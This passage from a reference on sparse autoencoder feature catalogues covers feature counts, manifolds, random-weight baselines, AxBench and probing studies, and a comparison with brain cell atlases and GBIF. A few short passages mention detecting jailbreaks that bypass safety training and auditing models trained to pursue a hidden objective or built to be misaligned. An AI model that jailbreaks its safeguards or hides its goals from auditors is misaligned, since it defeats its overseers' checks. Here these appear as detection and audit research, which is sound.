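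They repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had its own latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided.

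This relationship is more useful than an estimate of the total number of features. It suggests that an SAE would need roughly a billion live latents to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A catalogue could therefore give the frequency below which a concept probably has no entry. However, the rule comes from one layer of one model and from concepts with single-word names. Word counts can also be inaccurate, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The SAEs and the model were trained on very similar text, so the researchers couldn't tell whose training text determines which concepts get latents.

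A borough without its own latent may still be represented. The researchers pointed out that one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The test therefore measures only which concepts have their own latents, and the model could represent the listed concepts with fewer features than there are concepts. The researchers still took the missing boroughs as a sign that many more features remained to be found. They had no estimate of the total but thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take far more computing power than training the model had.

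### What the remaining error contains

An SAE's reconstruction error has not provided another way to estimate the total. If a layer had a fixed number of features and each needed one latent, the error should drop to a low level once the dictionary was wide enough, but no such point has appeared. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss fell approximately as a power law as they used more computing power. OpenAI's work also found clean regular relationships of this kind, called scaling laws, for dictionary width and sparsity.

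An SAE's reconstruction error can fall without the SAE finding more features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active at a time. Such an SAE could place a latent at every point in activation space and reconstruct everything perfectly, without revealing any structure. The OpenAI researchers therefore also tested whether their SAEs recovered features they already believed the model had. Wider dictionaries generally did better on that test, which is stronger evidence than the error alone.

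Interpretability researchers call the part of a network's activations that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter". In Claude 3 Sonnet, each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this error into a component that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. An SAE trained on the nonlinear component reconstructed its data less well, and had less interpretable latents, than one trained on the linear component. The paper suggests that the nonlinear component may contain fewer features that SAEs have not yet learned.

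Some of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error may come from the autoencoder itself or from structure in the network that doesn't fit its assumptions. A wider dictionary of the same type might never capture that structure. If so, treating all the error as undiscovered features would overestimate how many remain.

### Features that form curves

Some features may be manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as circles, rather than single directions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to 1 a.m. An SAE could cover the circle with four latents, or with 24 that each respond to about an hour. Both dictionaries would describe the same feature, but the second would have six times as many entries for it.

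Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how much of a dictionary such shapes could use up. They treat training as a decision about how to share N latents among features. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature alone. An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. The best policy is then to give one latent to each of the N most common features, so the dictionary finds as many features as it has latents. A manifold is different because extra latents can keep lowering its loss. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss continued to fall slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller arcs.

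The number of features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depends on whether feature frequency or the loss on each manifold falls faster. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature declines as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold declines as n^−β when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold among otherwise ordinary features caused an SAE with 100 million latents to find only 3 million features.

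The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers leave open whether it occurs in real SAEs. They don't know α or β for any real network, and their estimate of α from Gemma Scope is doubtful. Latent frequencies there declined with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74, and the researchers inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives an α of −0.26 for an exponent of −0.74, and the model requires α to be positive.

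Other evidence suggests that manifolds do less harm in practice. Every point on the experiment's circle was the same distance from the centre, whereas real features can be active at different strengths. When the researchers let the distance vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The Gemma Scope SAEs they checked also lacked the large groups of latents with nearly identical directions that would be expected if many latents were crowded onto a small manifold. Some SAEs did have 10 to 100 latents that were almost identical to a neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead.

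According to Michaud and colleagues, loss can show the same power-law decline whether an SAE is finding ever rarer features or dividing common manifolds ever more finely. A catalogue maker therefore can't tell from a smooth scaling curve which of these is happening.

### Whether there is a number to find

Peng and colleagues offer the best theoretical case for a definite total. Under their theory, which posits a fixed list of atomic features, an SAE is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², a dictionary of m latents is sure to recover only on the order of √m features, so quadrupling the width doubles the guaranteed number. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

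Hierarchies are compatible with this view, because a parent and its children can all be on the list. In their largest SAE for Google's embedding model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as narrower SAEs did, and a longer tail of specific ones. This is what we would expect if widening an SAE added to a stable list. Peng and colleagues say the length of the list is unknown and probably very large.

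The opposing view is that many concepts vary continuously, so they don't divide naturally into entries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that a growing body of evidence supports this. They distinguish two ways for an SAE to capture a manifold. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, or many latents can each cover one part. The number of latents per concept therefore depends on the SAE, even if every latent is accurate and useful.

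Continuity alone doesn't rule out a finite total, since we could count each manifold as one feature. But no current method reliably determines where one manifold ends and the next begins. Hierarchies also make counting difficult, because it's unclear how specific a feature can be. If hash browns count as a feature, hash browns in a diner might too, and each more specific feature would be rarer and harder to detect.

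For both reasons, it would be more informative to estimate how many features in a given layer occur at least once in a million tokens than to estimate a total for the whole network. Researchers should also state the matching rule and how the estimate changes with dictionary width. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that the estimate will level off as dictionaries grow. If it kept rising even at a fixed frequency threshold, that would be good evidence that the SAEs were dividing up continuous features.

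## Catalogue features against random and simpler baselines

Counting a network's features makes sense only if the latents reflect something the network has learned. A latent could instead reflect patterns in the text run through the network, and its catalogue page might look just as convincing. Researchers can check for this by building the same pages for an untrained network.

### Networks with random weights

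Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomized versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. In the second, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). The third was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, the researchers ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

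Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing. The noise control scored close to chance, as expected. But for Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the randomized versions overlapped with those for the trained model.

The sparse structure of language may explain this. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties and each column of D is the direction for one property. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

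Wx = (WD)z

The list z stays the same and only the directions change, so an SAE could find a latent for the word "Texas" in a network that has never learned anything about Texas. Real layers are not linear, but toy experiments suggested that random nonlinear layers also preserve this structure and may strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or strengthening the structure matters more.

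The page for such a latent can be accurate, since the latent does respond to "Texas" and its description correctly predicts when it will be active. But the page doesn't show that training gave the network a concept of Texas.

Latents in trained and randomized models did differ in how widely they spread their activation over different tokens. This was measured by the entropy −Σpₜ ln pₜ, where pₜ is the share of a latent's activation on token t. A latent active only on "Texas" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while latents in randomized models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, because the noise control also had high values. A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is better evidence of learning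 than one that always activates on the same word.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models. They cite earlier work that found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models of board games. In their own smallest models, the random versions also scored lower than the trained ones. Better tests include comparing latents with expert annotations, as in the protein study, and checking whether latents recur across seeds. A catalogue could use such tests to support its entries, since a high average description score is not enough.

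### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They set up the SAEs to match, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Two other types did about as badly, while a fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

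JumpReLU was one of the types that did badly here, although in GPT-2 its latents were more stable across seeds than TopK's. Several training runs may therefore produce the same wrong features. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones.

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of each SAE held at random values. The table gives the variance explained for JumpReLU SAEs and the editing score for BatchTopK SAEs, which select the strongest latents across a batch of inputs:

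| Part held at random values | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder, with limited movement | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test copies some latent values from one word to another. Copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language its people speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

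Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but on these two measures only the baseline whose decoder could change during training does. Its descriptions also scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. In the baseline with a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The version that did well isn't very random. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, the SAE can learn

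d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Among 73,728 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to the feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. The constraint therefore still allows a lot of learning.

In one comparison, the best single latent identified concepts such as sentiment with 70% accuracy whether the decoder was completely random or trained. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to choose which latents to copy, so it may find a useful combination in a dictionary with no meaningful entries. A catalogue user who picks the best of many latents for a task should therefore run the same search on a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues offer their baselines for this purpose and describe their work as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs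 in general.

### AxBench

An SAE could outperform a random dictionary and still do worse than a simple method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. For each of four layers across the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept and separate test examples that included near misses, such as a word used in a different sense.

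The simplest competitor was the difference in means:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. For steering, a judge model gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero.

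| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |

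Word counts detected concepts well without using the network, probably because the machine-written examples contained many telltale words. The detection test may therefore be easier than finding concepts in ordinary text. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, another simple baseline.

The last two rows are the most informative for someone using a catalogue. Selecting a latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually had a good detector, but not under the expected label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weak labels account for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. However, selecting latents this way did not improve steering.

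Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to correct the latents' labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They calculated how often each latent was active in each post, looked for latents that predicted a tag, and kept the 50 best matches that also strongly affected the model's output. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA for several forums, though not as well as prompting. When they instead tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's labels, their results were largely consistent with AxBench.

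This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what SAE latents can do. Dropping the requirement that latents strongly affect the output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing latents for their effects. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with the best matches, whereas someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good latent for it. They also consider steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for testing a label than for controlling a product.

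### Probes on labelled data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and a logistic regression on the SAE latents that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding the SAE classifier to the ordinary ones improved performance.

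To simulate this choice, they picked the method with the best score on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE classifier scores 0.91 and 0.88. The user would choose the SAE classifier and get a test score 0.01 lower than the ordinary classifier's. With plenty of balanced data, SAE classifiers had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

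The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns. They tried small training sets, classes of unequal size and incorrect labels, and found no meaningful average improvement. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as being in another language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

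Descriptions of the latents helped the researchers diagnose some failures. One classifier for the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the classifier's score on the changed test by 0.024. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes other cases in which apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

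Ordinary neurons may be a stronger baseline than commonly thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing how a model computes an answer. If this holds widely, a neuron catalogue could support this tracing without the uncertainty over which SAE dictionary to use, though polysemantic neurons would still be hard to describe.

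### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported their own negative results. They tested whether probes could recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safety training) absent from the training data. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

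Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on SAE reconstructions also lost 0.04–0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstructions had discarded some relevant information. Missing latents may explain part of the problem. Harmful intent might also be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

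Browsing the latents revealed a mistake in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other differences before the comparison, and the corrections also helped the linear probe. They acknowledge that correcting the data first makes SAEs look less useful than they were, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

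The team gave research on improving SAEs lower priority, citing these results together with AxBench and other studies. Its release of Gemma Scope 2 nine months later was mostly consistent with that decision. Smith and colleagues had said that they would keep SAEs as a tool and were particularly interested in using them to investigate unexplained behaviour, a use the Gemma Scope 2 researchers also emphasized. The suite also used two methods that the March report had tested: further training on chat data and a penalty for latents that are active too often.

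### Finding unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) argues that these failures concern known concepts and that SAEs remain promising for discovering unknown ones, which would reconcile the failures with the successful uses of catalogues. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control, so they can collect examples of it and learn a direction for that purpose. When researchers want to know why a model behaves strangely, they can't collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so a linear probe isn't a direct alternative. The paper suggests looking for unsuspected causes of bias in a model, or for unknown predictors of health outcomes.

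The cases in this reference mostly fit that argument. Noticing the flaw in DeepMind's data didn't require labelled examples of question marks. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" latent by checking which latents had changed, without naming the concept beforehand.

But discovery has baselines too, such as reading the strongest examples for a probe, searching the training data, or asking another language model to propose explanations. If these methods find the same concept with less work, the discovery is real but does little to justify training an SAE. The distinction in *Position* therefore explains why losing to a linear probe isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that SAEs would outperform these discovery methods in a fair comparison.

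Blind audits come closer to such a contest. Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors try to identify it, with SAE latents among their tools. The test is demanding because the auditors don't know what to look for, and the organisers can check their answer. But in one such audit, semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline, so success with SAE latents is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seems. SAEs would have a clearer advantage when auditors can't search the training data, as often happens with a model from another company.

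### Answers on request

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips the dictionary and describes an activation vector in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the vector and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector:

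x → description → x̂

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. An SAE has the same overall design, but with a sparse list of numbers in the middle instead of text. SAEs and attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal, but their outputs are still complex and need interpretation, which is the motivation given in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

The researchers tested NLAs on an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed even when they had no access to the model's training data and so could not search it. The researchers also used other methods to corroborate findings from their own audits. This evidence supports NLAs as a source of leads, but it doesn't show that every statement in a description is true.

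Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. If the verbalizer mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, the reconstructor might have learned to use "dogs" as a signal for something else. The word could then improve the reconstruction while misleading a human reader. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls the description in a similar example implausible but not necessarily false, because nobody can rule out that it reflects something in the model's computation. Deleting the mention of dogs and measuring the change in x̂ would show whether the word carries information, but not what it means. The control with random weights would also help here, since a capable language model might write a plausible description of an activation from an untrained network.

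The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, also produces its list of concepts on request. The list is quicker to scan than a paragraph, but a listed concept may play no part in the model's answer. Finding out would require an experiment on the activations.

Tools like these can replace a catalogue when someone wants to understand one activation in one text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a collaboration with Anthropic to bring NLAs to Neuronpedia, so users can try both approaches on the same site. But an NLA description has no permanent latent number, and two differently worded descriptions may or may not refer to the same feature. To learn how often a concept occurs, researchers would have to describe many activations and decide which descriptions match, in effect building another catalogue. A stored latent has a fixed direction that researchers can measure in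 any text, so they could check whether latents for baking or for dogs were active when the NLA mentioned dogs.

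## Brain cell-type censuses and biodiversity databases

Anyone comparing two catalogues of features must decide which entries refer to the same thing. Biologists make similar decisions when they sort brain cells into types for a census, or assign an animal to a species for a biodiversity database, which records where and when people found each species. They have had much longer to develop ways of checking these decisions.

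### How a cell-type census is made

Nearly all the cells in an animal have the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, so the RNA in a cell shows which genes are active. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, classified the cells of the whole mouse brain this way. Their method had five main steps:

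1. Cut the brain into regions, separate the tissue into single cells, and count the RNA copies of each gene. The researchers profiled about 7 million cells from 317 mice and kept about 4 million after discarding damaged cells and debris.
2. Group cells with similar gene activity, and split the groups repeatedly. The final atlas has 5,322 of these clusters.
3. Arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, which here has 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes.
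4. Image slices of another mouse's brain with MERFISH, a technique that shows where RNA copies are in the tissue. The researchers measured 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells and matched each cell to the cluster it most resembled.
5. Align the slices with the Common Coordinate Framework, a standard three-dimensional map of the mouse brain.

The hierarchy in step 3 depends on correlations between clusters. Suppose three genes have average activities of (9, 1, 0) in one cluster, (8, 2, 0) in a second and (0, 1, 9) in a third. The first two clusters have a correlation of 0.99, while the first and third have a correlation of −0.66, so the first two belong on the same branch. Yao and colleagues used genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, because these genes best separated the broad groups.

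To test the clusters, Yao and colleagues repeatedly held out a fifth of the cells and checked whether a classifier could assign them to the right group. Its median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. This shows that the groups are fairly consistent, but the test used gene activity, which also defined them. The researchers acknowledge that some clusters may not be true cell types.

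Kimberly Siletti and her colleagues produced a similar census of the human brain in 2023. Scientific American reports that they sampled 106 locations in the brains of three men and included one sample of motor cortex from a woman. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters from more than 3 million cell nuclei. The subclusters are more detailed but less robust. The taxonomy groups the clusters into 31 superclusters, and the team named all but one of these based on the literature and where the cells came from. The exception contained neurons from most parts of the brain, which the team called "splatter" neurons because of how they looked on a two-dimensional map of the data, so the name gives readers almost no information about the cells.

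The number of clusters in a brain-cell census depends heavily on the sample and the method, so the mouse census having over ten times as many clusters as the human one doesn't mean that mice have more types of brain cell. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* follows the count for one group of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. An early large study found three types and a later one found six, and the number kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next as researchers sequenced more cells in more detail. Zeng (2022), in *What is a cell type and how to define it?*, notes that researchers could in theory keep subdividing clusters forever. The same difficulty arises when researchers widen a sparse autoencoder.

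### Checking types with other measurements

Gene activity alone can't show whether a cluster of cells matters to the brain. A better test is whether the cells also resemble one another in traits that weren't used to form the cluster.

Position is one such property. Yao and colleagues found that each subclass has its own pattern of locations, and that cells with similar gene activity tend to be in the same region or in regions with a common developmental origin. This is strong evidence for the subclasses, but it is not entirely independent, because they also considered position when they revised the groups.

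The most thorough early test was a census of the primary motor cortex, which helps control movement. Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, combined evidence on gene activity, gene regulation, position, shape, electrical behaviour and connections. *Recent advances in deciphering oligodendrocyte heterogeneity with single-cell transcriptomics* reports that the combined analysis of seven datasets produced 116 types, 90 of them neuronal. A companion paper, *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, used more than 500,000 cells and a stricter standard, and counted far fewer neuronal types, just over 56, as highly replicable across analysis methods, sequencing technologies and kinds of data.

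Patch-seq measures the electrical behaviour, gene expression and shape of the same neuron. A researcher attaches a fine glass tube to the living cell, records its electrical behaviour, and then extracts its RNA. The cell's shape can be reconstructed afterwards from a dye. According to Zeng, a Patch-seq study of mouse motor cortex by Scala and colleagues found that the three properties agreed well at the level of subclasses. Within a subclass, shape and electrical behaviour changed gradually from one genetic type to the next, and some types contained neurons that differed considerably.

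Gouwens and colleagues had a similar problem with inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex, so they defined new types at a level between subclasses and the finest genetic clusters. At that level, researchers could predict a neuron's genetic type from its shape and electrical behaviour, and vice versa. This is a sensible way to choose how finely to divide the cells because it depends on agreement between measurements rather than on the settings of one clustering program.

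Other properties have matched the genetic types less well. Neurons in one subclass can send their long fibres to quite different places, and Zeng says these differences don't readily correspond to genetic types. The best match so far is in the retina, where separate studies of anatomy, function and gene activity all found roughly 130 types of neuron.

In *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) used Patch-seq data to link genetic cell types with shapes and electrical behaviour, and estimated the density of each kind of cell across the mouse brain. They say that existing atlases lacked this combination.

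### Looking for the same types in a second fly

Another test is to look for the same types in a different animal. The hemibrain, a map of about half of one fruit fly's brain, proposed 5,235 types of neuron based on shape. About 90% of the types were new, and all of these came from one side of a single brain. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each type as a prediction and looked for it in FlyWire, a map of all 139,255 neurons in another fly's brain:

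| Result | Types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

The researchers estimated that 99% of the hemibrain's neurons had a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire, so the types were missing mostly because it was hard to divide similar neurons into the same groups. The hemibrain's makers had deliberately split groups when they were uncertain. The hemibrain also cuts off neurons that extend beyond its edge, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

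The unstable SAE latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied behave similarly, since each training run divides much the same region differently.

Schlegel and colleagues responded by proposing to define a cell type as a group of cells that resembles a group in another brain more than it resembles any other cells in its own. For example, if group P in one fly has a similarity of 0.8 to group Q in the same fly and 0.9 to a group in a second fly, P counts as a separate type. If P and Q had a similarity of 0.95, the match in the second fly would not justify separating them.

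The same rule could help match latents across two training runs. Besides setting a minimum similarity, a researcher could check whether each latent resembles its match more than it resembles any other latent in its own dictionary. If several near-duplicates fail this test, the catalogue could treat them as one entry.

The fly maps also let researchers check how often connections recur. Schlegel and colleagues looked in FlyWire for the hemibrain's connections between cell types and found 53% of them. Even between the two sides of FlyWire, only about 60% recurred. But connections with more than ten synapses, the contact points between neurons, recurred over 90% of the time. These stronger connections were 16% of the total but contained about 79% of all synapses. Researchers could use a similar threshold for attribution graphs if they first measured how often a connection of a given strength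 reappears with a different set of transcoders.

### Types without clear boundaries

Some disagreements about cell types would remain even with perfect measurements. In the cortex, some excitatory neurons vary gradually from the upper layers to the lower ones. Cells at the two ends are clearly different, but no obvious boundary separates them. Zeng and Sanes proposed in 2017 that gaps in the variation should define types, which works only where there are gaps. In a 2022 review, Zeng considers a hierarchy more meaningful than an exact number of types, because it can show that the broad divisions are clearer than the fine ones.

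A cluster may also represent a temporary state instead of a cell type. A neuron that has just been active, for example, uses some genes that it didn't use an hour earlier. Yao and colleagues partly tested this by collecting about 16% of their cells during the dark phase of the mice's day. No cluster consisted only of dark-phase cells, but 335 clusters contained none, which could reflect a real difference or just the smaller sample.

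Zeng argues that evolution provides a basis for deciding which groups of cells are real types. New cell types arise when an existing type duplicates and the copies diverge, and each type has transcription factors that maintain its identity. Biologists have used a similar idea for species. The definition of a species as animals that can breed together has many exceptions, but biologists can reconstruct relationships systematically by comparing genomes.

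Interpretability has no comparably well-supported theory of why features should form separate units. Peng and colleagues propose atomic features that would explain this, but the existence of such features is still an assumption. Without a well-supported theory, agreement between several methods is the best available reason to prefer one way of dividing features over another.

### Standard names for cell types

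Biologists can agree on names before they settle these disputes. The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network (BICAN), a consortium of the US National Institutes of Health, is making atlases of human, macaque, marmoset and mouse brains. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) describes these atlases as versioned community standards. The human brain taxonomy has a version number, 1.0.0, and its own identifier, so researchers can specify exactly which set of clusters they used.

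The Cell Ontology provides a shared list of cell types and their definitions. *Cell type discovery and representation* suggests that its editors decide whether a single report is enough evidence for a new type, and that they keep a provisional list of types awaiting independent validation.

The definitions can be quite precise. *Cell type discovery using single-cell transcriptomics* names one type the "TESPA1-expressing MTG cortical layer 2 excitatory neuron, human". MTG is the middle temporal gyrus, a region of the cortex. The definition lists three genes that the cells selectively express and one, KCNIP1, that they don't express. The last condition helps other researchers recognize evidence against assigning a cell to this type. Few descriptions on feature pages include a similar condition.

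Editors of the Cell Ontology also use a language model to draft definitions, as *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2026) explains. Their prompt asks for the general class of cell, followed by the characteristics that distinguish the type. The editors then check the claims against references and remove redundant information. Automated interpretation also uses a language model to draft descriptions, but a person does not review every entry. Human review is practical for thousands of cell types but not for tens of millions of latents, so a feature catalogue would have to reserve it for the entries that people cite.

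### Records of species

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) is the largest portal for biodiversity data. Its basic entry is an occurrence, which records that someone found a species at a particular place and time. *Taxonomic bias in biodiversity data and societal preferences* (Troudet, Grandcolas and colleagues, 2017) analysed 626 million occurrences.

Some occurrence records refer to a museum specimen and others only to a sighting. An expert who doubts a beetle's identification can re-examine the specimen, but a sighting without a photograph leaves nothing to check. A comparison of Norwegian records, *Contrasting spatial, temporal and environmental patterns*, found more recorded species in the main groups than Norway is known to have. Possible reasons include misidentified species, incorrect locations and recently introduced species. The researchers recommended giving specimens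 more weight than observations.

Specimens also fix the meaning of names. When biologists name a species, they designate a type specimen, and the name stays with that specimen even if the description later changes. If one species turns out to be two, the one that includes the type specimen keeps the old name, and the other needs a different one. If two people have named the same species, the older name usually takes priority and the newer one becomes a synonym. Lists of synonyms let a search for either name find the records for both.

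GBIF's scale makes new kinds of research possible. *Unveiling global species abundance distributions* used the number of occurrence records for each species to estimate how common it is, then studied how many species are rare or common worldwide. For birds, these counts correlated with independent estimates of abundance at 0.69–0.76. This explains only about half of the variation, so the counts are more reliable for broad patterns than for any one species.

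Such counts also reflect who collected the records. Volunteers have helped contribute at least 80% of GBIF's data since 2010, and they may look especially for rare species. *The City Nature Challenge as an urban BioBlitz*, a study of volunteers' records in Berlin, notes that people more often photograph eye-catching species such as birds and flowering plants. Boakes, McGowan and colleagues (2010) assembled about 170,000 bird records from two centuries for *Distorted Views of Biodiversity* and found that changes in how people collect data can also distort apparent trends in biodiversity.

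In 2016, GBIF's records of Japanese bumblebees came disproportionately from Osaka and Hyogo in the west, although bumblebees are more common in the north. *Utilization of photographs taken by citizens for estimating bumblebee distributions* attributes this to the locations of the museums that shared their data. Photographs from volunteers covered a wider area and included 15 species, compared with ten in GBIF.

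### How feature catalogues compare

Interpretability researchers have compared their work with biology before. OpenAI likened the networks in Microscope to model organisms, and the announcement of Neuronpedia compared the site to databases of genomes and proteins. The item-by-item comparison here is this reference's own:

| | Cell-type census | GBIF | Browser of SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | A group of similar cells | One record of a species | One latent of one SAE |
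| Physical reference | Cells from known parts of a brain | A museum specimen, for some records | The weights of the model and the SAE |
| Independent check | Position, shape, electrical behaviour, another brain | Re-examination of a specimen or photograph | Steering, connections, other training runs |
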